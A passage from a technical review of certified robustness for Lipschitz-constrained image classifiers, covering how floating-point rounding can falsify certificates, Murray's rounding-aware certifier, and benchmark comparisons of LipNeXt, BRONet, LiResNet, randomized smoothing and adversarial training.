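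The altered network was 98.33% accurate, down from 98.40%. Biases don't affect Lipschitz constants, so the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found an image within that distance that the network classified differently. The same method refuted 204 certificates on Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 2.5% and 7.9% of those issued. The true numbers may be higher, since the search can miss counterexamples.

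### A separate allowance for rounding

Using a larger Lipschitz constant would not solve the problem. In the example with the large bias, inputs of 0.34 and 0.35 give outputs that are 0.0625 apart, and so do some inputs that are much closer together. Rounding can make the output jump by this fixed amount however small the change in the input, so no useful constant can bound the ratio of output change to input change.

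Murray keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and bounds the rounding errors separately. Let m be the computed lead of the predicted class over a rival, and L the Lipschitz constant for that pair of classes. Let E₀ be a bound on the rounding error in the lead at the input x, and E₁ a bound that holds at every input within ε of x. The new test is

m − L·ε − E₀ − E₁ > 0.

If m is the computed lead of the predicted class over a rival at input x, and E₀ bounds the rounding error in m, then the exact lead at x is at least m − E₀. At any other input within ε of x, the exact lead is smaller by at most L·ε, where L is a Lipschitz bound on the lead, and rounding lowers the computed lead by at most a further E₁. If m − E₀ − L·ε − E₁ is positive for every rival, the float32 network's prediction cannot change within ε of x.

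The two error bounds come from a calculation that runs through the network layer by layer. Let r be an upper bound on the length of the vector that enters a ReLU layer with weight matrix W, and D a bound on the rounding error that this vector already carries. Apart from small terms for the bias and for numbers close to zero, the error after the layer is at most

(‖W‖₂ + κ‖|W|‖₂)·D + κ‖|W|‖₂·r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The first term is the old error, stretched by the layer, and the second is new error. For a layer with n inputs, κ is about n + 1 times the relative error of a single operation, as long as that product is small. For the 3,072 input values of CIFAR-10, κ is about 0.0002 in float32. In float16 it exceeds 1 and the bound is useless. The method also checks at each layer that no number can exceed the largest value the format can hold.

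A bias of one million makes r very large in the next layer, so the trick shows up in the bounds. Murray's certifier issued no certificates for the altered networks at the usual radii. It also rejected all the counterexamples from the first search. Murray also adapted Gram iteration to run in float64 with a proven bound on its rounding errors, which cut the time to compute the CIFAR-10 network's constants from many hours to 19.5 seconds.

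### What the allowance costs

The table shows Murray's results for float32 networks, in per cent. "Exact" is the CRA ignoring rounding in the network. The last column uses tighter error bounds, which Murray obtained by running a float64 copy of the network on each input and measuring how much the two differ. HIGGS is a set of particle-physics measurements, and EMNIST extends MNIST to letters.

| Data | ε | Clean accuracy | CRA, exact | CRA, float32 | CRA, float32 with measurements |
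|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4 | 95.4 | 95.2 | 95.3 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1 | 79.5 | 78.5 | 79.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7 | 36.0 | 17.0 | 27.5 |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 71.9 | 62.7 | 59.1 | 62.0 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 83.1 | 75.4 | 74.5 | 75.0 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 83.6 | 71.3 | 68.3 | 70.1 |

Without the measurements, the CIFAR-10 network loses more than half of its CRA because its inputs have a large norm relative to the certified radius ε. Rounding errors grow with the input norm, which is about 207 times ε on CIFAR-10 and 35 times ε on EMNIST. The 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers but loses less than one percentage point, so network size does not explain the difference. Width has a smaller effect. Widening the HIGGS network from 128 to 1,024 units per layer raised the loss in certified inputs from 0.4 to 5.9 percentage points without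 the measurements. With them, the loss was at most 1.4 points.

In float64, no input lost its certificate when rounding error was taken into account. In float16, no input was certified. Bfloat16 is coarser still, and Murray's certifier would not certify a network that has layers with 256 or more inputs. Many accelerators multiply in a low-precision format but add up the products in float32, which should keep the errors much smaller. Murray leaves an analysis of this to future work.

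Murray compared his certifier with ERAN, a public verification tool that also accounts for rounding in the network. ERAN bounds each unit separately, for perturbations measured in the maximum norm. Murray chose ERAN's radius so that it had to cover only a subset of the perturbations his own certificates cover. In float64, ERAN had the higher CRA on CIFAR-10, 41.3% against 36.0%. ERAN's own float32 mode certified almost nothing on four of the five image networks, so Murray modified it to count only part of the float32 rounding. Although this change favours ERAN, its CRA on CIFAR-10 still fell to 3.0%, while that of Murray's certifier was 27.5%. On MNIST, the modified ERAN was slightly ahead, at 96.7% against 95.3%. Murray's certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, and ERAN took 92 to 547 on a graphics processor. All five networks were trained with GloRo, which prepares them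 for Lipschitz certificates, so the comparison is weak evidence about networks trained for other verifiers.

Murray's certifier works only for dense ReLU networks, so it cannot certify the networks with the best certified accuracy on images. He expects the theory to cover convolutions with zero padding, but residual connections and activations that round their results would need additional error terms. The proof assistant Rocq has checked the theory, but the certifier is an unverified Python program that Murray wrote with the help of generative AI. In his tests, it exactly reproduced the verified certifier's results on the three original networks.

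### What to check before relying on a certificate

The Lipschitz constant should be an upper bound computed from the final weights in the format the network will run in. This also applies to networks designed to be 1-Lipschitz, since L = 1 holds only to the extent that their layers are orthogonal.

A few tests with known answers can reveal errors in the certifier. An input with tied top scores must get a radius of zero. In a ReLU network without biases, halving the weights of one layer and doubling those of the next must leave all radii essentially unchanged. An attack that succeeds within a certified radius also proves that the certificate is false.

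The risk from rounding in the network depends on who supplied the weights. Murray's searches suggest that it is small for a float32 network that the user trained, with certificates at radii around 0.1. If the weights come from an untrusted source, a certificate that doesn't allow for rounding offers little protection, even if the network is accurate and the certifier is formally verified.

The software that runs the network also has to match the assumptions of the proof. Murray found that TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, replaces float32 results smaller in magnitude than about 10⁻³⁸ with zero, which the standard theory of rounding does not allow for. He derived slightly larger error bounds for this case, but Rocq has not checked them. He also cites 2025 work by Szász and colleagues, who built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only when the computer adds numbers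 in a particular order or uses a particular precision. A certificate for such a network may therefore hold on one machine but not another.

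## What certified robustness costs in accuracy, data and computation

Certified networks misclassify many photographs that ordinary classifiers get right, and the best certified networks need far more parameters and training images than the early ones did. The Lipschitz constraint may not cause all of the loss in accuracy, because small networks and small training sets lower accuracy too.

### Results on the standard benchmarks

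The table gives Euclidean results in per cent and parameters in millions. "Generated" means that training also used artificial images from a diffusion model, which learns to produce new images resembling its training set. The LiResNet rows show an extended version from *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023), which adds large orthogonal dense layers after the convolutions. Most of the other figures come from comparisons by Lai and colleagues and from those in the LipNeXt paper by Hu and colleagues.

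| Data | Network | Parameters | Generated | Clean | CRA 36/255 | CRA 72/255 | CRA 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AOL | 136 | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| | SLL | 236 | no | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| | LiResNet | 83 | no | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| | BRONet | 68 | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| | LipNeXt | 64 | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| | LipNeXt | 256 | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
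| | LiResNet | 83 | yes | 87.0 | 78.1 | 66.6 | 53.5 |
| | BRONet | 68 | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| | LipNeXt | 512 | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | AOL | 136 | no | 43.7 | 33.7 | 26.3 | 20.7 |
| | SLL | 236 | no | 47.8 | 36.7 | 28.3 | 22.2 |
| | LiResNet | 83 | no | 53.0 | 40.2 | 28.3 | 19.2 |
| | BRONet | 68 | no | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
| | LipNeXt | 64 | no | 53.3 | 41.3 | 30.5 | 21.8 |
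| | LipNeXt | 256 | no | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| | LiResNet | 83 | yes | 62.1 | 50.1 | 38.5 | 29.0 |
| | BRONet | 68 | yes | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 |
| | LipNeXt | 512 | yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| ImageNet | LiResNet | 98 | no | 47.3 | 35.3 | 25.1 | 16.9 |
| | BRONet | 86 | no | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| | BRONet | 86 | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 |
| | LipNeXt | 1,000 | no | 55.9 | 40.3 | – | – |
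| | LipNeXt | 2,000 | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

LipNeXt has the highest clean accuracy and the highest CRA at 36/255 on all three datasets. Hu and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet network, also with two billion parameters, for ε = 1. It has a clean accuracy of 41.0% and a CRA of 22.4%, so training for the larger radius lowers clean accuracy by 16 points. A LiResNet with 51 million parameters reached only 18.8% clean accuracy and 14.2% CRA.

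Differences of a point or two in the table mean little, because published results for the same method can differ by that much. Lai and colleagues report a CRA of 48.4% at 36/255 for LiResNet with generated images on CIFAR-100, 1.7 points below the original paper's figure. Hu, Leino and colleagues list SLL at 51.3% for 108/255 on CIFAR-10, four points above the value in the table. Their figure probably predates the erratum that Araujo and colleagues published in October 2023.

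LipNeXt's reported 55.2% on CIFAR-100 with generated images may be a misprint. Its accuracy falls by 8 points between radius 0 and 36/255 and then by 16 points between 36/255 and 72/255, but in every other CIFAR-100 row the first drop is larger.

### Accuracy traded for radius

On CIFAR-10, AOL gives up clean accuracy to certify more images at large radii. Out of 10,000 test images, it classifies 1,340 fewer correctly than the larger LipNeXt trained without generated images, but certifies 570 more at a radius of 108/255. SLL also certifies more images than both LipNeXts at that radius, although Hu and colleagues name AOL as the only exception to their network's lead.

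The same trade-off appears within one architecture, between the two LipNeXt models. Quadrupling the parameters raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.5 points and CRA at 36/255 by 2.0, but lowered CRA at 108/255 by 2.6. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to robust overfitting, in which a network that is large for its training set keeps improving on the training images while its robustness on new ones declines.

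AOL's strength at large radii may not come from its layers. The networks in the table were trained with different losses and radii, and Béthune and colleagues produced a similar trade-off in their temperature experiments by changing only the loss.

### Comparison with ordinary classifiers

Hu, Leino and colleagues also used an unconstrained classifier, a ResNeXt-101 pre-trained on 940 million photographs. With only its last layer retrained, it reached 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 86% on CIFAR-100 and 82% on Tiny ImageNet. LipNeXt's best results are 92.7%, 63.6% and 45.5%, so the gap is about 1 point on CIFAR-10 (10 classes), 22 on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and 36 on Tiny ImageNet (200 classes).

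These gaps reflect differences in training data as well as the constraint. The ResNeXt had been trained on a vast number of additional photographs, while the LipNeXt for Tiny ImageNet was trained without generated images. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary residual network in the experiments by Anil and colleagues reached 95.3%. The best LipNeXt trained without generated images is about 10 points lower, and the best one trained with them is less than 3 points lower.

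Clean errors account for most of the loss at small radii. The medium-sized BRONet that Lai and colleagues attacked had a CRA of about 70% at 36/255 on CIFAR-10, so about 30 of every 100 test images did not count toward it. The network misclassified 19 of them without any perturbation and another 5 under attack. The remaining 6 withstood the attack but had no certificate. At 108/255, clean errors stay at 19, but successful attacks rise to 18 and missing certificates to 22.

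### Comparison with adversarial training

In experiments by Chiron and colleagues, an adversarially trained network had 87.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 61.9% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 0.5. At the same radius, a LiResNet by Hu, Leino and colleagues had 74.3% clean accuracy and 52.2% certified robust accuracy (CRA). The adversarially trained network is ahead by about 13 points in clean accuracy and 10 in robust accuracy, but only the LiResNet's 52.2% is guaranteed.

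It is fairer to compare both kinds of network under attack. Extrapolating the medium-sized BRONet's accuracy under AutoAttack to ε = 0.5 gives about 59%, only 3 points below the adversarially trained network. Much of the difference between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is therefore probably because the certified radii are smaller than the true ones.

### Comparison with randomized smoothing

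Randomized smoothing also gives guarantees, and its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is higher. The table shows clean accuracy followed by CRA, both in per cent, from a comparison by Hu, Leino and colleagues. The 2022 version of smoothing uses a diffusion model to remove the noise from each noisy copy before classifying it. Most methods use different networks or settings for different radii.

| Method | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.75 | ε = 1 |
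|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, 2019 | 75.0 / 61.0 | 75.0 / 43.0 | 65.0 / 32.0 | 66.0 / 22.0 |
| Smoothing with a denoiser, 2022 | 91.2 / 79.3 | 91.2 / 65.5 | 87.3 / 48.7 | 81.5 / 35.5 |
| Best other smoothing result | 84.3 / 74.9 | 80.1 / 63.4 | 80.1 / 51.9 | 56.1 / 39.8 |
| LiResNet | 87.0 / 69.5 | 74.3 / 52.2 | 70.0 / 41.7 | 68.1 / 35.1 |

LiResNet beats the original smoothing method at every radius but trails the best smoothing result by 5 to 13 percentage points. LipNeXt has probably narrowed the gap a little. Its CRA is 81.7% at ε = 36/255 and 68.6% at ε = 72/255. Interpolating between them gives about 72% at ε = 0.25, compared with 79.3% for the best smoothing result.

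On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues chose ε = 1 because smoothing research commonly uses that radius. However, their results table compares LipNeXt's 22.4% only with other Lipschitz networks, so it doesn't show how LipNeXt compares with smoothing.

A smoothing certificate, unlike a Lipschitz one, is usually allowed a 0.1% chance of being false, so we would expect up to ten false certificates among 10,000. Reducing that chance requires more noisy copies of the image. Smoothing already takes thousands of passes through the network to certify one image, and up to 100,000 according to Prach and colleagues, while a Lipschitz network needs only one.

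The computation also limits how precisely researchers can measure smoothing's CRA. According to Hu and colleagues, most studies certify at most 1,000 test images. At a CRA around 40%, that gives a margin of error of about 3 points, only slightly smaller than the 5-point lead over LiResNet at ε = 1.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Leino points out that the CIFAR-10 classes are far enough apart that robustness at the usual radii need not reduce accuracy. Some loss would be unavoidable if, say, a cat image and a dog image were less than 2ε apart. The image halfway between them would then lie within ε of both, so no classifier could be both correct and robust at ε on the two. Leino's completeness theorem implies that the Lipschitz constraint need not reduce accuracy in principle either.

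The separation argument concerns images whose labels are already known. The nearest-example rule works perfectly on a well-separated training set, but the training image nearest to a new photograph of a cat may well show a dog. Even if a robust classifier that also works on new images exists, training may not be able to find it from 50,000 examples.

Hu, Leino and colleagues attribute much of the accuracy loss to limited network capacity. The original LiResNet stopped improving beyond about a dozen 512-channel blocks, and at that size it could not overfit the CIFAR-10 training set. They suspect that each layer's Lipschitz bound is slightly too large and that these errors multiply with depth, so training restricts deep networks more than necessary.

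To remedy this, they added dense layers, which have many parameters but take little computation. Eight such layers raised CRA at 36/255 on CIFAR-10 from 70.0% to 73.4%, while sixteen gave only 73.7%. Orthogonal weights and a residual form raised CRA with eight layers to 75.6%, and better use of generated images raised it to 78.1%. Spatial mixing layers, which they tried as a substitute for attention, added at most 0.3 points.

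However, more capacity was not enough by itself. Without generated images, the larger network reached only 69.2%, slightly less than the smaller network reached with them. Béthune and colleagues had also shown that 1-Lipschitz networks can fit random labels almost perfectly, so any lack of capacity must limit their ability to classify with large margins, rather than merely to classify correctly.

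Optimisation also affects CRA. With the same convolutional layers and training data, CRA on CIFAR-10 was 78.1% when the dense layers used the Cholesky method or the matrix exponential, and 77.2% with the Cayley transform. All three produce orthogonal matrices, so the difference is probably due to how easily the networks train. Dense layers without an orthogonality constraint learned slowly at first, but after 300 to 600 epochs they overtook SLL and Sandwich layers.

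LipNeXt reaches 92.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 81.7% certified accuracy at radius 36/255, which is the best evidence that the accuracy loss at small radii is not inherent. There is no comparable result for CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, where the larger gaps could come from any of these practical problems. The separation argument can't be used to determine which.

### What generated images add

Hu, Leino and colleagues trained a diffusion model on each dataset's own training images and used it to generate new labelled images. They then used an ordinary classifier to score how well each image matched its label, and discarded the lowest-scoring 20%. The table gives CRA (%) at 36/255 for different mixtures of real and generated images in each training batch.

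| Real : generated | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| real only | 69.2 | 39.0 |
| 1 : 1 | 76.5 | 48.5 |
| 1 : 2 | 77.1 | 49.2 |
| 1 : 3 | 78.1 | 50.1 |
| generated only | 75.4 | 47.6 |

Training on generated images alone worked better than training on real ones alone, by 6 points on CIFAR-10 and almost 9 on CIFAR-100. Hu, Leino and colleagues argue that generated images are easier to classify on average. Real training sets contain outliers and images near the boundary between classes, and a constrained network uses much of its capacity to memorise them. Ordinary networks can easily fit such images and learn from them, which may explain why adding too many generated images can lower their accuracy.

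Limited capacity does not seem to be the whole explanation, because larger networks would then gain much less from generated images. On CIFAR-10, these images raised CRA at 36/255 by 7.7 points for BRONet, which has 68 million parameters, and by only slightly less, 6.0 points, for a LipNeXt with 256 million. Hu and colleagues used generated images for the opposite reason, to stop large networks from overfitting.

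The gain was smaller on ImageNet, at 3.1 points for BRONet. This would make sense if data were the bottleneck, because ImageNet already has over a million real training images. But Lai and colleagues also used proportionally fewer generated images for ImageNet, 2 million compared with 4 million for the 50,000 real images in CIFAR-10.

The ResNeXt that filtered the generated images was pre-trained on 940 million photographs, so the method depends on data beyond the original training set. However, filtering contributed only about 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100, so most of the benefit came from the generated images themselves.

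### Larger networks

Hu and colleagues tested how LipNeXt's accuracy grows with its size, using 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and ε = 1. The table gives clean accuracy followed by CRA, both in per cent. The networks in the middle column have 32 blocks and an increasing number of channels. Those in the last column have 2,048 channels and between 8 and 128 blocks.

| Parameters (millions) | More channels | More blocks |
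|---|---|---|
| 64 | 40.5 / 22.9 | 30.7 / 22.4 |
| 128 | 43.5 / 24.5 | 43.5 / 24.7 |
| 256 | 45.8 / 26.2 | 45.8 / 26.2 |
| 512 | 48.5 / 28.2 | 47.0 / 26.9 |
| 1,000 | 51.7 / 30.0 | 47.5 / 26.8 |

Doubling the parameters by adding channels raised CRA by 1.6 to 2.0 points each time, and the gains showed no sign of shrinking. Adding blocks helped less and less, and going from 64 to 128 blocks did not help at all. Among networks with a billion parameters, 32 blocks gave the best result.

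The evidence about depth is less reliable than it appears in the table, because Hu and colleagues report two CRAs for the network with 128 blocks and 2,048 channels, 26.8% and 28.9%. The difference is larger than the effect of most doublings. If the higher figure is correct, adding blocks was still helping at that size.

On all 1,000 classes, doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters raised CRA by 1.3 points at ε = 1 and 0.9 points at 36/255. At that rate, raising CRA at ε = 1 from 22.4% to 30% would take about six more doublings, or more than 100 billion parameters.

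Training on generated images can help a much smaller network reach similar certified accuracy. With 86 million parameters and 2 million generated images, BRONet reached 40.7% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 36/255, half a point below a LipNeXt model with more than twenty times as many parameters. However, LipNeXt's clean accuracy was 4.7 points higher, and it used no generated images on ImageNet. Training a network of LipNeXt's size on generated images might improve results further.

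### Seven layers on equal budgets

It is hard to tell from published results which type of layer is best, because each paper uses its own architecture, loss and training time. Prach and colleagues compared seven types of convolutional layer in the same kind of network, with the same loss and optimiser. They trained networks of four sizes, from about 1.5 million to 100 million parameters, for a fixed time on one A100 graphics processor. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each layer type, network size and dataset.

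The table shows the best CRA (in per cent) at 36/255 that any model size reached after 24 hours. Imagenette is a small set of larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes.

| Layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 61.5 | 31.4 | 21.0 | 79.9 |
| BCOP | 61.5 | 31.2 | 17.2 | 80.1 |
| Cayley | 61.1 | 30.5 | 19.5 | 75.8 |
| CPL | 65.2 | 33.2 | 20.3 | 82.4 |
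| LOT | 64.6 | 32.5 | 21.9 | – |
| SLL | 62.8 | 30.5 | 18.8 | 78.0 |
| SOC | 66.3 | 34.9 | 21.2 | 78.4 |

SOC was best on both CIFAR datasets, LOT on Tiny ImageNet and CPL on Imagenette. CPL, SLL and SOC contain a skip connection, and AOL and LOT start training as the identity function. Prach and colleagues think these features explain why these five generally did better than BCOP and Cayley, which have neither. SLL fits the pattern poorly, since AOL beat it on three of the four datasets.

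The methods differed more in computation than in accuracy. During training, CPL was slightly slower than an ordinary convolution, and SOC took about three times as long as one. AOL and SLL were about as fast as an ordinary convolution in small networks but slower in large ones. BCOP, Cayley and LOT were much slower, and the largest LOT network did not fit into 80 gigabytes of memory.

The Fourier methods need a lot of computation because they use a separate matrix for every frequency. For c channels, an s × s image and a batch of b images, applying the Cayley layer's matrices takes about b·s²·c² multiplications, and computing them takes about s²·c³. Ignoring constant factors, when there are more channels than images in the batch, constructing the layer takes more work than applying it. LOT repeats matrix multiplications of this size in each of its ten Newton steps and must store the intermediate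 results for backpropagation.

If the weights are stored after training, AOL and BCOP run as fast as ordinary convolutions, while CPL and SLL need two convolutions per layer and SOC needs several. Prach and colleagues recommend CPL overall, SOC when computation is plentiful, and AOL or BCOP when predictions must be fast.

The ranking of the layers changes with the setting. Lai and colleagues trained the LiResNet architecture with different layers, using generated images. On CIFAR-10, CRA at 36/255 was 78.3% for BRO, 78.2% for SOC, 77.7% for Cayley, 76.8% for SLL and 76.4% for LOT. LOT came last, but memory limits allowed it only two convolutional layers in the main part of the network, compared with twelve for BRO and SOC. The layers differed by at most 1.9 points, much less than the gain from generated images.

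Newer software has reduced the computation needed for exact orthogonality. The Orthogonium library's default convolution takes at most 1.13 times as long as an ordinary one on ImageNet, with batches of 256 images. But Boissin and colleagues add that training for certificates usually needs more epochs, so the total computation can still be much higher.

### Training time on ImageNet

Hu and colleagues measured training time per epoch on a machine with eight H100 graphics processors. LiResNet, with 51 million parameters, took 5.3 minutes, and BRONet, with 86 million, took 10.5. LipNeXt took 8.9 minutes with one billion parameters and 17.8 with two billion. The smaller LipNeXt has about twelve times as many parameters as BRONet but takes about 15% less time per epoch.

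Number formats account for part of this advantage. LipNeXt trained in bfloat16, which modern processors handle very quickly. LiResNet had to use float32 because it occasionally produced numbers too large for stable training in bfloat16. BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers, each stored as two 32-bit values, so each takes about as much memory and computation as a 64-bit number. Hu and colleagues did not time LipNeXt in float32, so it is unclear how much of the speed comes from the architecture.
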